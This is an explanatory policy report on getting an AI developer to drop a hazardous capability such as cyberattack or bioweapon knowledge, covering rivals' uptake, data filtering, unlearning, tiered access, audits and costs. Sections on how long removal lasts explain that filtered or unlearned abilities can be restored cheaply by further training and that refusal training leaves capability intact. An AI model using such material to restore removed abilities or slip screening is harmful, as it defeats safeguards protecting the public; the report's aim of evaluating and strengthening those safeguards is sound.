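# Getting an AI developer to drop a hazardous capability without moving it to rivals

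## What it means to drop a capability, and why rivals matter

AI developers mostly sell general-purpose models. Customers can use the same model to draft letters, write software, answer questions about chemistry and look for security holes in programs. Some of these abilities are hazardous, because people with bad intentions can buy access too. Suppose that a government, an investor or a developer's own board wants to end one hazardous ability and keep the company alive. How could anyone get a profitable company to give up part of what it sells? And if the company does give it up, will the hazardous ability become less available overall, or will competitors sell it instead?

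### What counts as dropping a capability

A *capability line* is a distinct hazardous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, together with the research, products and contracts that build or sell it. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the line for software flaws would include the research behind Mythos, an April 2026 model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting them. It would also include Project Glasswing, the working group through which Anthropic gave a select consortium access to Mythos, according to the WIRED article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (June 2026).

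In software engineering, *deprecation* means marking a feature that its makers intend to remove. Here it means the planned ending of a capability line by a developer that stays in business. This can range from banning certain uses to ending the research.

Deprecation is usually hard because of a *portfolio barrier*, which is anything elsewhere in the business that makes one product line difficult to drop. Examples are a model that several products share, a contract that bundles the hazardous ability with harmless ones, and a promise to investors. Anthropic faced a shared-model barrier in June 2026. It had sold Fable 5, a model of the same grade as Mythos, to the public with blocks on its answers about biology and cybersecurity. The model still had the underlying ability, and the Trump administration restricted it because officials believed that users could disable the blocks. The investor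 barrier probably grew that autumn, when Anthropic listed its shares and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on the first day, since people who buy at such prices presumably expect every profitable line to continue.

Deprecating a capability is easy to confuse with withdrawing a model version. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. During those two weeks, Anthropic still had the model and was negotiating to sell it again. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*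 (2026). That decision held back one version of a general model, so it did not drop a capability either.

A pause in development is different again. Under a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) summarises, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and halt all further training of any model that fails, which holds back its harmless abilities along with the dangerous one. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 had a broader aim. The company put off the early training of its next model by six weeks and held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller-scale internal research continued, as UA.News noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This fits *We Must Pace the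 Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), had asked in September for capabilities in general to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

Deprecation is narrower than a pause, and developers intend it to last. The difference matters because most writing about rivals concerns pauses. A lab that pauses risks its whole position in the field, while a lab that drops one line risks its business in that line, plus whatever the portfolio barriers add.

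### How a capability moves

*Migration* is the movement of a capability, its customers or its builders to other developers after one developer stops. It can take five routes.

1. Customers switch. A security firm whose usual model no longer looks for software flaws opens an account with another lab.
2. Buyers re-let contracts. A defence ministry cancels its agreement with a supplier that refuses certain work, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic according to *AI 156 Part 1*, and signs with a competitor.
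3. Staff leave. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, as Dubach recounts in *Two Anthropics*, and their know-how went with them.
4. Rivals do the research themselves. OpenAI privately released a cybersecurity model of its own in mid-April 2026, the same month in which Mythos appeared.
5. Others copy released weights. The maker of an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, deletes the files from its site, and the copies on other people's machines go on working.

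Some routes are faster than others. A customer can switch in an afternoon if a comparable product exists, while a rival that starts from nothing may need a year or more of research. If the weights were copied before the developer dropped the capability, it is already too late, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar point about governments, which may lose the ability to impose restraint later if they permit the release of even one catastrophically dangerous system.

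### The leakage rate

To put a number on migration, let R be the reduction in hazardous supply at the developer that stops, and let I be the increase in hazardous supply by others that the stop causes. The *leakage rate* is then

L = I / R

Supply could mean tasks completed or users served, as long as R and I use the same unit and cover the same period. Climate economists use this kind of ratio to measure emissions that move abroad when one country restricts them.

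Most of the difficulty is in telling which growth in rivals' capability the stop causes. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, told WIRED in June 2026 that other models would match Mythos and Fable within months, with open-source models slightly later. Logan Graham of Anthropic had talked in April about preparing for wide availability in 6, 12 or 24 months. If they are right, rivals will acquire the ability whether or not Anthropic keeps it, and growth that would have happened anyway is not leakage. That growth still matters because it gives the customers of a developer that stops somewhere to go, and limits how long any single stop can keep the ability scarce.

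The decision depends on L. If L is zero, no one replaces what the developer gives up, so the regulator can ignore rivals and consider only whether the harm avoided is worth the loss to the firm and its honest users. If L is one, others replace everything the developer gave up, and total supply doesn't change. A regulator who expects this should focus on a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer in the relevant market, or have a reason other than the quantity supplied for stopping one firm. If L is between zero and one, total supply falls by R × (1 − L). The regulator then has to ask whether the smaller reduction still justifies the loss, and whether it could lower L by closing one of the routes, for instance by also restricting the most likely new supplier.

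L can fall below zero if rivals ease off when one developer does. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals slow somewhat in response to one lab's restraint, though such restraint achieves only 27% of the risk reduction of a common rule.

Whether harm falls depends on the leakage rate, L, and the *relative hazard*, k, which is the harm per unit of use at the rivals that take over divided by the harm per unit at the developer that stopped. Harm falls when k × L is less than one. Stopping reduces harm even with full leakage if the use moves to developers with better safeguards, but increases it at a leakage rate of one half if the rivals are more than twice as dangerous per unit of use. The second case deserves more attention because the developers most willing to stop are probably also more careful.

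### Does a stop by one firm achieve anything?

Many people in the industry hold that *unilateral restraint*, a limit that binds one developer but not its rivals, only changes who leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) accepts that one lab could pause immediately, but says this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes the mechanism: if one developer pauses to install safety measures and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

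Anthropic used to promise a pause whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its firmest promises now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate top-tier research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause but has not committed to one.

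*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) puts the same reasoning in game-theoretic terms, arguing that a firm does better to accelerate whatever its competitors do. If they hold back, it gains a first-mover advantage by accelerating, and if they accelerate, it becomes obsolete by holding back. This argument depends on being first mattering a great deal. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also treated careful development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain from defecting. However, they noted that late entrants can free-ride on the front-runner's research and sometimes do better than the front-runner, and they presented their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

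They also listed limited exposure to loss if others do not reciprocate among the conditions that help firms cooperate. This seems important here because a developer that drops one capability and keeps improving everything else risks far less than one that pauses. The argument about losing the lead is therefore weaker for that developer, though the argument about losing the dropped capability's customers still applies in full.

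People inside the laboratories clearly believe in the competitive trap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that no lab can slow down alone. However, OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that belief is convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down.

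On the opposing view, a stop by one firm buys time, removes a supplier and can set a norm.

The argument that stopping buys time depends on how followers keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models, reuse proven methods and buy the same training data later at a lower price. On this account, Chinese models trail by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow so closely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) expresses the same idea in equations. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the leader each month. When the leader stops, the gap narrows, so diffusion contributes less and the follower has to rely increasingly on its own research. Stopping therefore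 buys a limited amount of time. The estimates in months are uncertain because there is little evidence about copying, and they compare two countries. A rival in the same country with ample computing power may depend much less on following the leader.

When a supplier is removed, not all of its customers switch to a rival. ChinaTalk argues that revenue given up by American labs would not necessarily go to Chinese ones, and the same could be true between two American firms if the remaining products are worse or more expensive. But it matters which customers go without. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, asked whether the June restrictions reduced risk or mainly slowed down the people trying to make systems safer. If the customers who go without are mostly defenders, a low leakage rate is less of a success than it looks.

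The argument from norms is the most ambitious and has the thinnest evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and he does not extend it to stopping AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a company sets the most effective example when it is in front, but admits that such a company also speeds up the field. Anthropic also hoped that governments would see the dangers in time and coordinate with it on safeguards too demanding for one company. After two and a half years, Anthropic concluded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that parts of its theory of change had worked and others had not.

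Others would go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines a verifiable three-month pause by Anthropic alone. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said in the past that they would stop if others did, and the post expects that they would face heavy pressure to follow and that no one else would catch up much in three months. As a precedent, it notes that after Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, the president of Germany's federal information security office called for a national AI safety institute. The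 post acknowledges that its scenario is highly speculative.

Some readers of the post disagreed. One thought a firm can make this move only once, and that it would make a global pause less likely. Another thought withholding Mythos had worked as a signal because the danger was specific and easy to understand, whereas the general worries behind a pause would not be. By that reasoning, closing one named capability line should send a clearer signal than a general pause, at least where the developer can show outsiders what the capability does.

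## Deciding what exactly has to stop

Once a capability line has been named, a regulator still has to choose the *depth of the stop*, which is how far the developer must go in ending it. A company that agrees to give up cyberattack tools could add a clause to its contracts or close a research department, and could claim to have kept its word either way. Until the regulator sets the depth, no one can work out what the stop will cost or whether rivals will fill the gap.

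### Five depths

| Depth | What it prevents | What the developer keeps | How the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban: contracts forbid certain uses | Misuse by customers who respect their contracts | The model, the ability, the staff and nearly all customers | Change the wording |
| Restricted access: only vetted users get the ability | Most casual misuse by the public | The model, the ability and the income from vetted users | Admit more users or loosen the screening |
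| Withheld release: no outsider gets the model | All outside use, unless someone steals the model | A finished model for its own use | Release it |
| Removal: the model lacks the ability | Misuse by anyone who has the model, until someone retrains it | The data, the know-how and perhaps an older, unaltered model | Train again on the full data |
| End of research: nobody at the company works on the ability | Deliberate improvement of the ability | Old models and what the staff remember | Rebuild the team, which may take months |

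A use ban, restricted access or a withheld release leaves the ability in the model. Developers also train models to refuse hazardous requests, which is easily mistaken for removing the ability. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists refusal training separately from methods that limit what a model is able to do. It warns that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability unchanged. Training a model to refuse to write an attack program therefore goes no deeper than restricting access, however firmly the model refuses.

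The right depth depends on whom the regulator is worried about. Restricting access may be enough to stop strangers who open an account. If the worry is people who hold the model's files, because they stole them or because the developer published them, only removing the capability helps, since a developer can't screen requests on somebody else's computer. A regulator who distrusts the developer itself has to end the research, and even then the developer keeps its old models.

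A more complete stop isn't always better. Removing the capability takes it away from defenders as well as attackers, and researchers whose project ends may take what they know to a competitor.

### Where developers draw the line

Most large developers have already written down where they think a hazardous ability begins. Their safety policies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

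OpenAI's policy has two thresholds, High and Critical. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Anthropic's policy at the time set similar thresholds at significant help for people with an undergraduate science degree and substantial help for state weapons programmes.

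Anyone writing the terms of a stop could start from these definitions, because they describe an ability in advance and developers already test for it. But a developer whose model crosses a threshold only has to add safeguards. It has to stop only if those safeguards fall short, and not every policy requires even that. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies can also rewrite these policies, as Anthropic has done.

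OpenAI's choice of 2021 as its baseline is useful because that date is fixed. If the comparison were with whatever competitors sell today, every developer could argue that its own model adds nothing, and the threshold would rise as the capability spread. Anthropic made roughly this argument in June 2026, after Amazon researchers had used Claude Fable 5 to obtain information about conducting a cyberattack. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the company replied that any sufficiently capable model, including its own older Opus 4.8, could have found the same weakness. That may well have been true, but a threshold that allows this argument can't support a stop by one firm, because the firm can make the argument as soon as a second firm catches up.

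Thresholds have a more basic problem with skills that serve both attack and defence. *Entanglement* is the degree to which a hazardous ability rests on the same knowledge and skills as useful ones. Software security is an extreme case, because a flaw must be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to companies that run critical infrastructure so that they could find and patch flaws in their systems. A threshold for "finding serious flaws" would cover these companies' work as well as the attackers'. A threshold for "finding flaws with bad intent" would separate the two, but nobody can measure intent by testing a model, because the intent is the user's.

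Useful and hazardous capabilities also overlap in biology, though perhaps less completely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that data about pathogens helps models assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. In its view, removing all such material would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. A developer therefore needs to work out how much of the hazardous capability it can remove before the useful capability suffers.

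### Taking the ability out of a model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Most of what it knows about pathogens comes from documents about pathogens, so a developer can remove those documents before training or try to erase that knowledge afterwards.

Removing hazardous documents from the training data before training is called *data filtering*. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents the following procedure for filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons.

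1. They collected scientific papers that experts had labelled as hazardous or as ordinary biology. The hazardous ones were a fairly harmless proxy for truly dangerous material.
2. A program searched every training document for terms typical of the hazardous papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in.
3. A *classifier*, a small model that sorts text into categories, scored the remaining documents, and the researchers discarded those above a cut-off.
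4. They trained new models from scratch on the rest, and trained a twin on the unfiltered collection for comparison.

The screening added less than 1% to the cost of training. In practice, the researchers used the classifier only for the final stage of training, and only in one of two versions. For the main stage, they discarded everything the word search caught, about 8% of the documents.

Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The version trained without filtering answered about half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gives 25%. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that trained the models, reports that the best filtered versions fell nearly to the level of guessing without notable loss of unrelated knowledge. The stricter version, which relied on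 the word search throughout, scored slightly lower still on WMDP-Bio but also did a little worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model of unspecified size. Its score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, losing a third of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. However, the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove, and the result is weak evidence about a model that knows a great deal.

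Chen and colleagues also give some idea of how hard the sorting is. Filtering too aggressively did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents failed on real ones. When they added it as a second check, the hazardous score went up slightly.

Filtering training data seems, so far, to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous field and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual *tokens* (words or fragments of words), whereas others had removed whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation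 to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered one. Both gaps widened with model size, which matters because developers sell much larger models than these.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw the same trend in models that read protein sequences. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. The models stayed about as good at predicting other proteins.

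*Unlearning* starts from a finished model. The developer assembles a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well. It then adjusts the model's parameters to worsen performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the retain set, and tests both. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards random noise. Unlearning costs much less than retraining from scratch and is the readily available remedy for an existing model.

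Hazardous and harmless tasks are also entangled. They share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so changes aimed at the hazardous ones spread to ordinary science, as *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that filtering removes the harmless uses of a dual-use concept along with the harmful ones, and that current unlearning methods may only obscure knowledge that is still in the model.

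In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered what a model learned about an unwanted subject into a reserved set of parameters during training, then set those parameters to zero. The method is meant to work even when some documents are mislabelled. They note that when the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* work catches 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, their method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did, but it slowed general learning by about 6%.

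### How long removal lasts

Anyone who has a model's files can train it further, so removal lasts only until someone teaches the model the missing material. Unlearning is the easiest kind of removal to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took one-thirteenth as much text after unlearning as after token filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered twin after further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

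Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text, and they restored their own largest protein model for about $80. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made reversal harder by combining filtering with periodic training that pushed the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, restoring medical ability then took 20 times as much text as after filtering alone, but this was still only around two million tokens, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's training text.

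The protection therefore comes mainly from the scarcity of the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the proxy papers and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Removal restricts a model's users much more than its developer. The difficulty of finding the text may stop an amateur, but it won't stop a company that has just sorted its training data and knows exactly which documents it took out.

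A filtered model can also still use hazardous text that someone gives it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from documents that are each harmless on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that filtering works against some unwanted abilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

Nearly all the evidence concerns facts about biology and medicine, which is probably the most important gap for current products. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. Finding software flaws doesn't fit either description well. A model presumably picks up much of this skill from ordinary programming, and a developer can't filter out programming and still sell a coding assistant. Roland, Cubuktepe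 and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did remove cybersecurity as a subject, but they measured how well a model predicted cybersecurity papers, which is very different from measuring whether it can break into a computer.

Removing the capability therefore looks feasible for parts of biology. For cyberattack skills, restricting access is probably the most a developer could accept without also giving up its coding products.

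### Selling one model with two levels of access

The leading developers have split access to their strongest cyber models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer blocks, to selected organisations. When Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July 2026, after the government order, Anthropic had added further blocks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some cybersecurity questions then went to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

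This design has a commercial advantage because a customer who triggers the screening still gets an answer. But entanglement means that the screening also catches honest users. Within days, some complained that Fable 5 was censoring basic questions in biology and restricting coding. Anthropic said that some routine coding tasks would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests". If a developer loosens the screening to please these customers, it also weakens the stop, and outsiders may not notice.

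OpenAI has split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Axios reported in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's highest, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Everyone else gets a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

In both cases, the product the public uses still contains the ability, and the stop depends on screening that has to work every time. Roland and colleagues propose a sturdier design. They added a small module to a model for each sensitive field, and trained it so that documents from a field always updated that field's module but only sometimes updated the shared parts. When they switched a module off, the model behaved much as if it had never read those documents. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity,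 nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run yielded five versions of the model, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

With such a design, a developer could sell the public a version with the capability removed and sell vetted customers the full model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler variant, in which the developer trains one filtered model and connects it to a database of the missing material only for trusted users. Either way, the developer keeps its whole line of work on the capability, including the research and the best-paying customers. A regulator who wants that work to end should not accept a split product as proof that it has.

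### How an outsider can tell

A use ban is the easiest to confirm on paper, because anyone can read the published terms and an auditor can read the private contracts. Enforcement is harder to check. The outsider should ask how the developer looks for breaches and how many accounts it has closed for them, since a large developer that has never closed one is probably not looking.

To check that access is restricted, independent testers can open ordinary accounts, submit an agreed set of hazardous and harmless tasks, and count how often each kind is blocked. They should repeat the test without notice, because the developer can change the screening overnight. They should also test every route to the model. Customers could reach Fable 5, for example, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic. An auditor also needs to check the list of vetted users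 against the admission criteria, because access is no longer restricted if the developer adds every customer who signs a large contract.

It is easy to confirm that a developer has not released a model to the public, but outsiders can't see private use, such as the partners' early work with Mythos. To establish that no one outside the developer has the model, and to learn how the developer uses it internally, an auditor needs the records of who has run it.

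Removal calls for the most technical evidence. The basic test compares the altered model with an unfiltered twin. The altered model should score near chance on hazardous questions and about the same as the twin on everything else. Testers need more than one set of questions, because a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they built stricter versions of the test. Testers should also examine the model in the form people will run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail once someone compresses the model, a common way to make it cheaper to run, and warns regulators who rely on unlearning for safety certification. Testers should also measure how much further training it takes to bring the ability back, and report what that training would cost.

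All of this depends on access that developers rarely give. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for an open-weight model, but EleutherAI found that no developer had described its method, the amount of data it removed or the measured effect. Developers may also disclose filters for the wrong material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but defers filters for individual harms. A developer that claims to have removed a capability should at least publish the three items that EleutherAI found missing.

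The end of research is the hardest to verify. An auditor can check budgets, staff assignments and computing use, and can ask whether the developer has deleted the specialised data and the old models. But a company that closes its cyberattack team and goes on improving its coding models may rebuild the ability unintentionally. The best check is probably to run the same hazardous-capability tests on every new general model. If the scores rise above the threshold again, the capability has returned, even if the company has no team dedicated to it.

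## Counting what the developer gives up

The further a stop goes, the more the developer usually gives up. A regulator needs to estimate that loss before choosing how to bring about the stop, because an inducement that is too small will fail. The developer knows its own accounts best but has a reason to exaggerate its losses, so the regulator should be able to recalculate the estimate from its components.

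### The sum

The net cost per year of dropping a capability line is

C = m × (D + B) + P − S − E

D is the line's annual sales, and B is the annual sales of other products the developer loses with it. The margin, m, is the share of each dollar of sales left after the costs of serving the customer. P is the yearly value of the position the developer loses in later markets. S is the other spending the developer avoids, such as safeguards and research staff. E is the expected liability it avoids, which is the chance of having to pay for harm multiplied by the likely amount.

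Suppose Developer A gets $400 million a year in revenue from a hazardous product line. If it drops the line, customers also take away $300 million a year of other business. At a 50% margin, Developer A loses $350 million of profit. It saves $60 million in safeguards and staff and $90 million in expected liability, so the net cost is $200 million a year, before counting any loss of competitive position.

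The bundled loss, B, can determine the result, but it is the hardest of these figures to check because it depends on a forecast of which customers would leave.

| Bundled sales lost per year | Profit lost on all sales | Net cost per year | Expected liability at which stopping would cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 million | $50 million | $140 million |
| $100 million | $250 million | $100 million | $190 million |
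| $300 million | $350 million | $200 million | $290 million |
| $600 million | $500 million | $350 million | $440 million |
| $1 billion | $700 million | $550 million | $640 million |

Developer A would gain by accepting an inducement worth $150 million a year only if it expected to lose less than $200 million of bundled sales. If it expected to lose no bundled sales, a moderately higher estimate of its legal risk would be enough to make stopping profitable.

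That estimate is very uncertain. An expected liability of $90 million could mean a 3% chance each year of a $3 billion judgment, and nobody has the data to tell 3% from 1% or 6%. Anthropic has warned investors that people harmed by its models could sue it and that its insurance may not be adequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so its expected liability may be much smaller than the expected harm to the public. The formula gives only the developer's cost, so a stop that costs Developer A $200 million could still be well worth it for everyone else.

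The profit margin used in this sum should deduct only the costs that would end with the sales. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, which left about 85 cents of each dollar. (An S-1 is the prospectus that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.) Yet the company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was only 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus. Operating margins also deduct costs such as research on future models, most of which would continue after a stop, so the right margin is probably closer to the higher figure. A developer that reports low profits may therefore still lose a lot by giving up a line of business.

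### Shared weights and bundled contracts

When several products run on one model, they share its weights, so removing an ability from the weights removes it from every product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the company's two models of November 2026, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore has no harmless everyday model in this generation. If it had to remove the cyber ability, it would have to alter or replace the model that most of its customers use.

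Shared weights also make D difficult to measure. OpenAI charges $40 per million tokens of Astra's output, whether the customer wanted an attack program or a slide deck, so its accounts don't record sales of hazardous help separately. An auditor would have to estimate them by sorting a sample of requests by subject and scaling the result up to all requests.

Developers avoid the cost of retraining by varying the model's responses by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model so that OpenAI can make it refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This keeps the other products intact, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the safeguards on GPT-6.2 may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing.

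Restricting access saves Developer A less than removing the ability would. As long as the ability remains in the weights, the developer has to keep paying for screening, and may have to pay more, so it would lose much of the $60 million in avoided costs. It would also lose some of the $90 million in avoided liability, because a user might still get past the screening. Restricting access loses fewer sales than removal, but because it also saves less, it isn't necessarily cheaper.

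Enforcing even a ban on certain uses costs a developer revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That is roughly $1.7–2.3 billion of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months. Much of this may have nothing to do with dangerous abilities, since it probably includes revenue from rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. But the sum is several times the revenue from Developer A's entire hazardous line, and it gives a company some reason not to look too closely for violations.

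When a customer buys several products together, dropping one can lose the developer the sales of the others. A bank may buy a coding assistant, a security scanner and a general chatbot from one supplier to avoid managing three. If the supplier drops the scanner, the bank may move everything to a rival that still sells all three. A large buyer can also end the whole relationship because the developer refuses to allow one use, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic.

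How many customers leave depends on how easily they can. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, which suggests that a bundled loss could arrive within weeks. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their software processes that they won't drop it just because another model is better. Both could be true of different customers. A firm that has rebuilt its compliance checks around the model may complain but stay, while one that calls it through a simple interface can leave easily.

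Anthropic has been moving large customers into multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Such contracts would slow customers' departures after a developer drops the hazardous ability, but if a contract promises that ability by name, the developer may have to refund the customer or wait for the term to end. A regulator estimating B should therefore ask for the largest contracts first and check when each contract expires, whether it mentions the ability, and how much the customer has used the ability. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers who each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. An auditor could examine a fair sample of them.

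### Staff, computing and long commitments

The people who build a hazardous ability usually do other work as well. A team that teaches models to break into software may also protect the company's own systems and improve its coding products. If the developer dismisses the team, it saves their salaries but loses this other work, and a rival may hire them. It could instead move them to another project, which would keep their skills but save no money. Developer A's $60 million counts as a saving only if the developer stops spending it or gets something equally valuable for it.

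The cost of stopping depends on whether the developer can sell the freed computing power, or *compute*, to other customers. At a 50% margin, Developer A spends $350 million a year to serve the $700 million of sales it would lose. Suppose $200 million of this pays for compute it has already contracted to buy. If those machines stand idle, Developer A still pays for them, and the net cost of stopping doubles from $200 million to $400 million. But if other customers are waiting and would pay just as much for the same machines, Developer A can replace all the lost sales and come out $150 million ahead, since it would still avoid the costs of safeguards and liability.

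Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to buy cloud computing at a minimum of $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The Indian Express cites a tally by *The New York Times* of up to $807 billion over the next decade, some of it conditional. Mint gives $900.9 billion for all long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. The totals differ mainly because some count only cloud contracts, while others add chips, data centres and payments that depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

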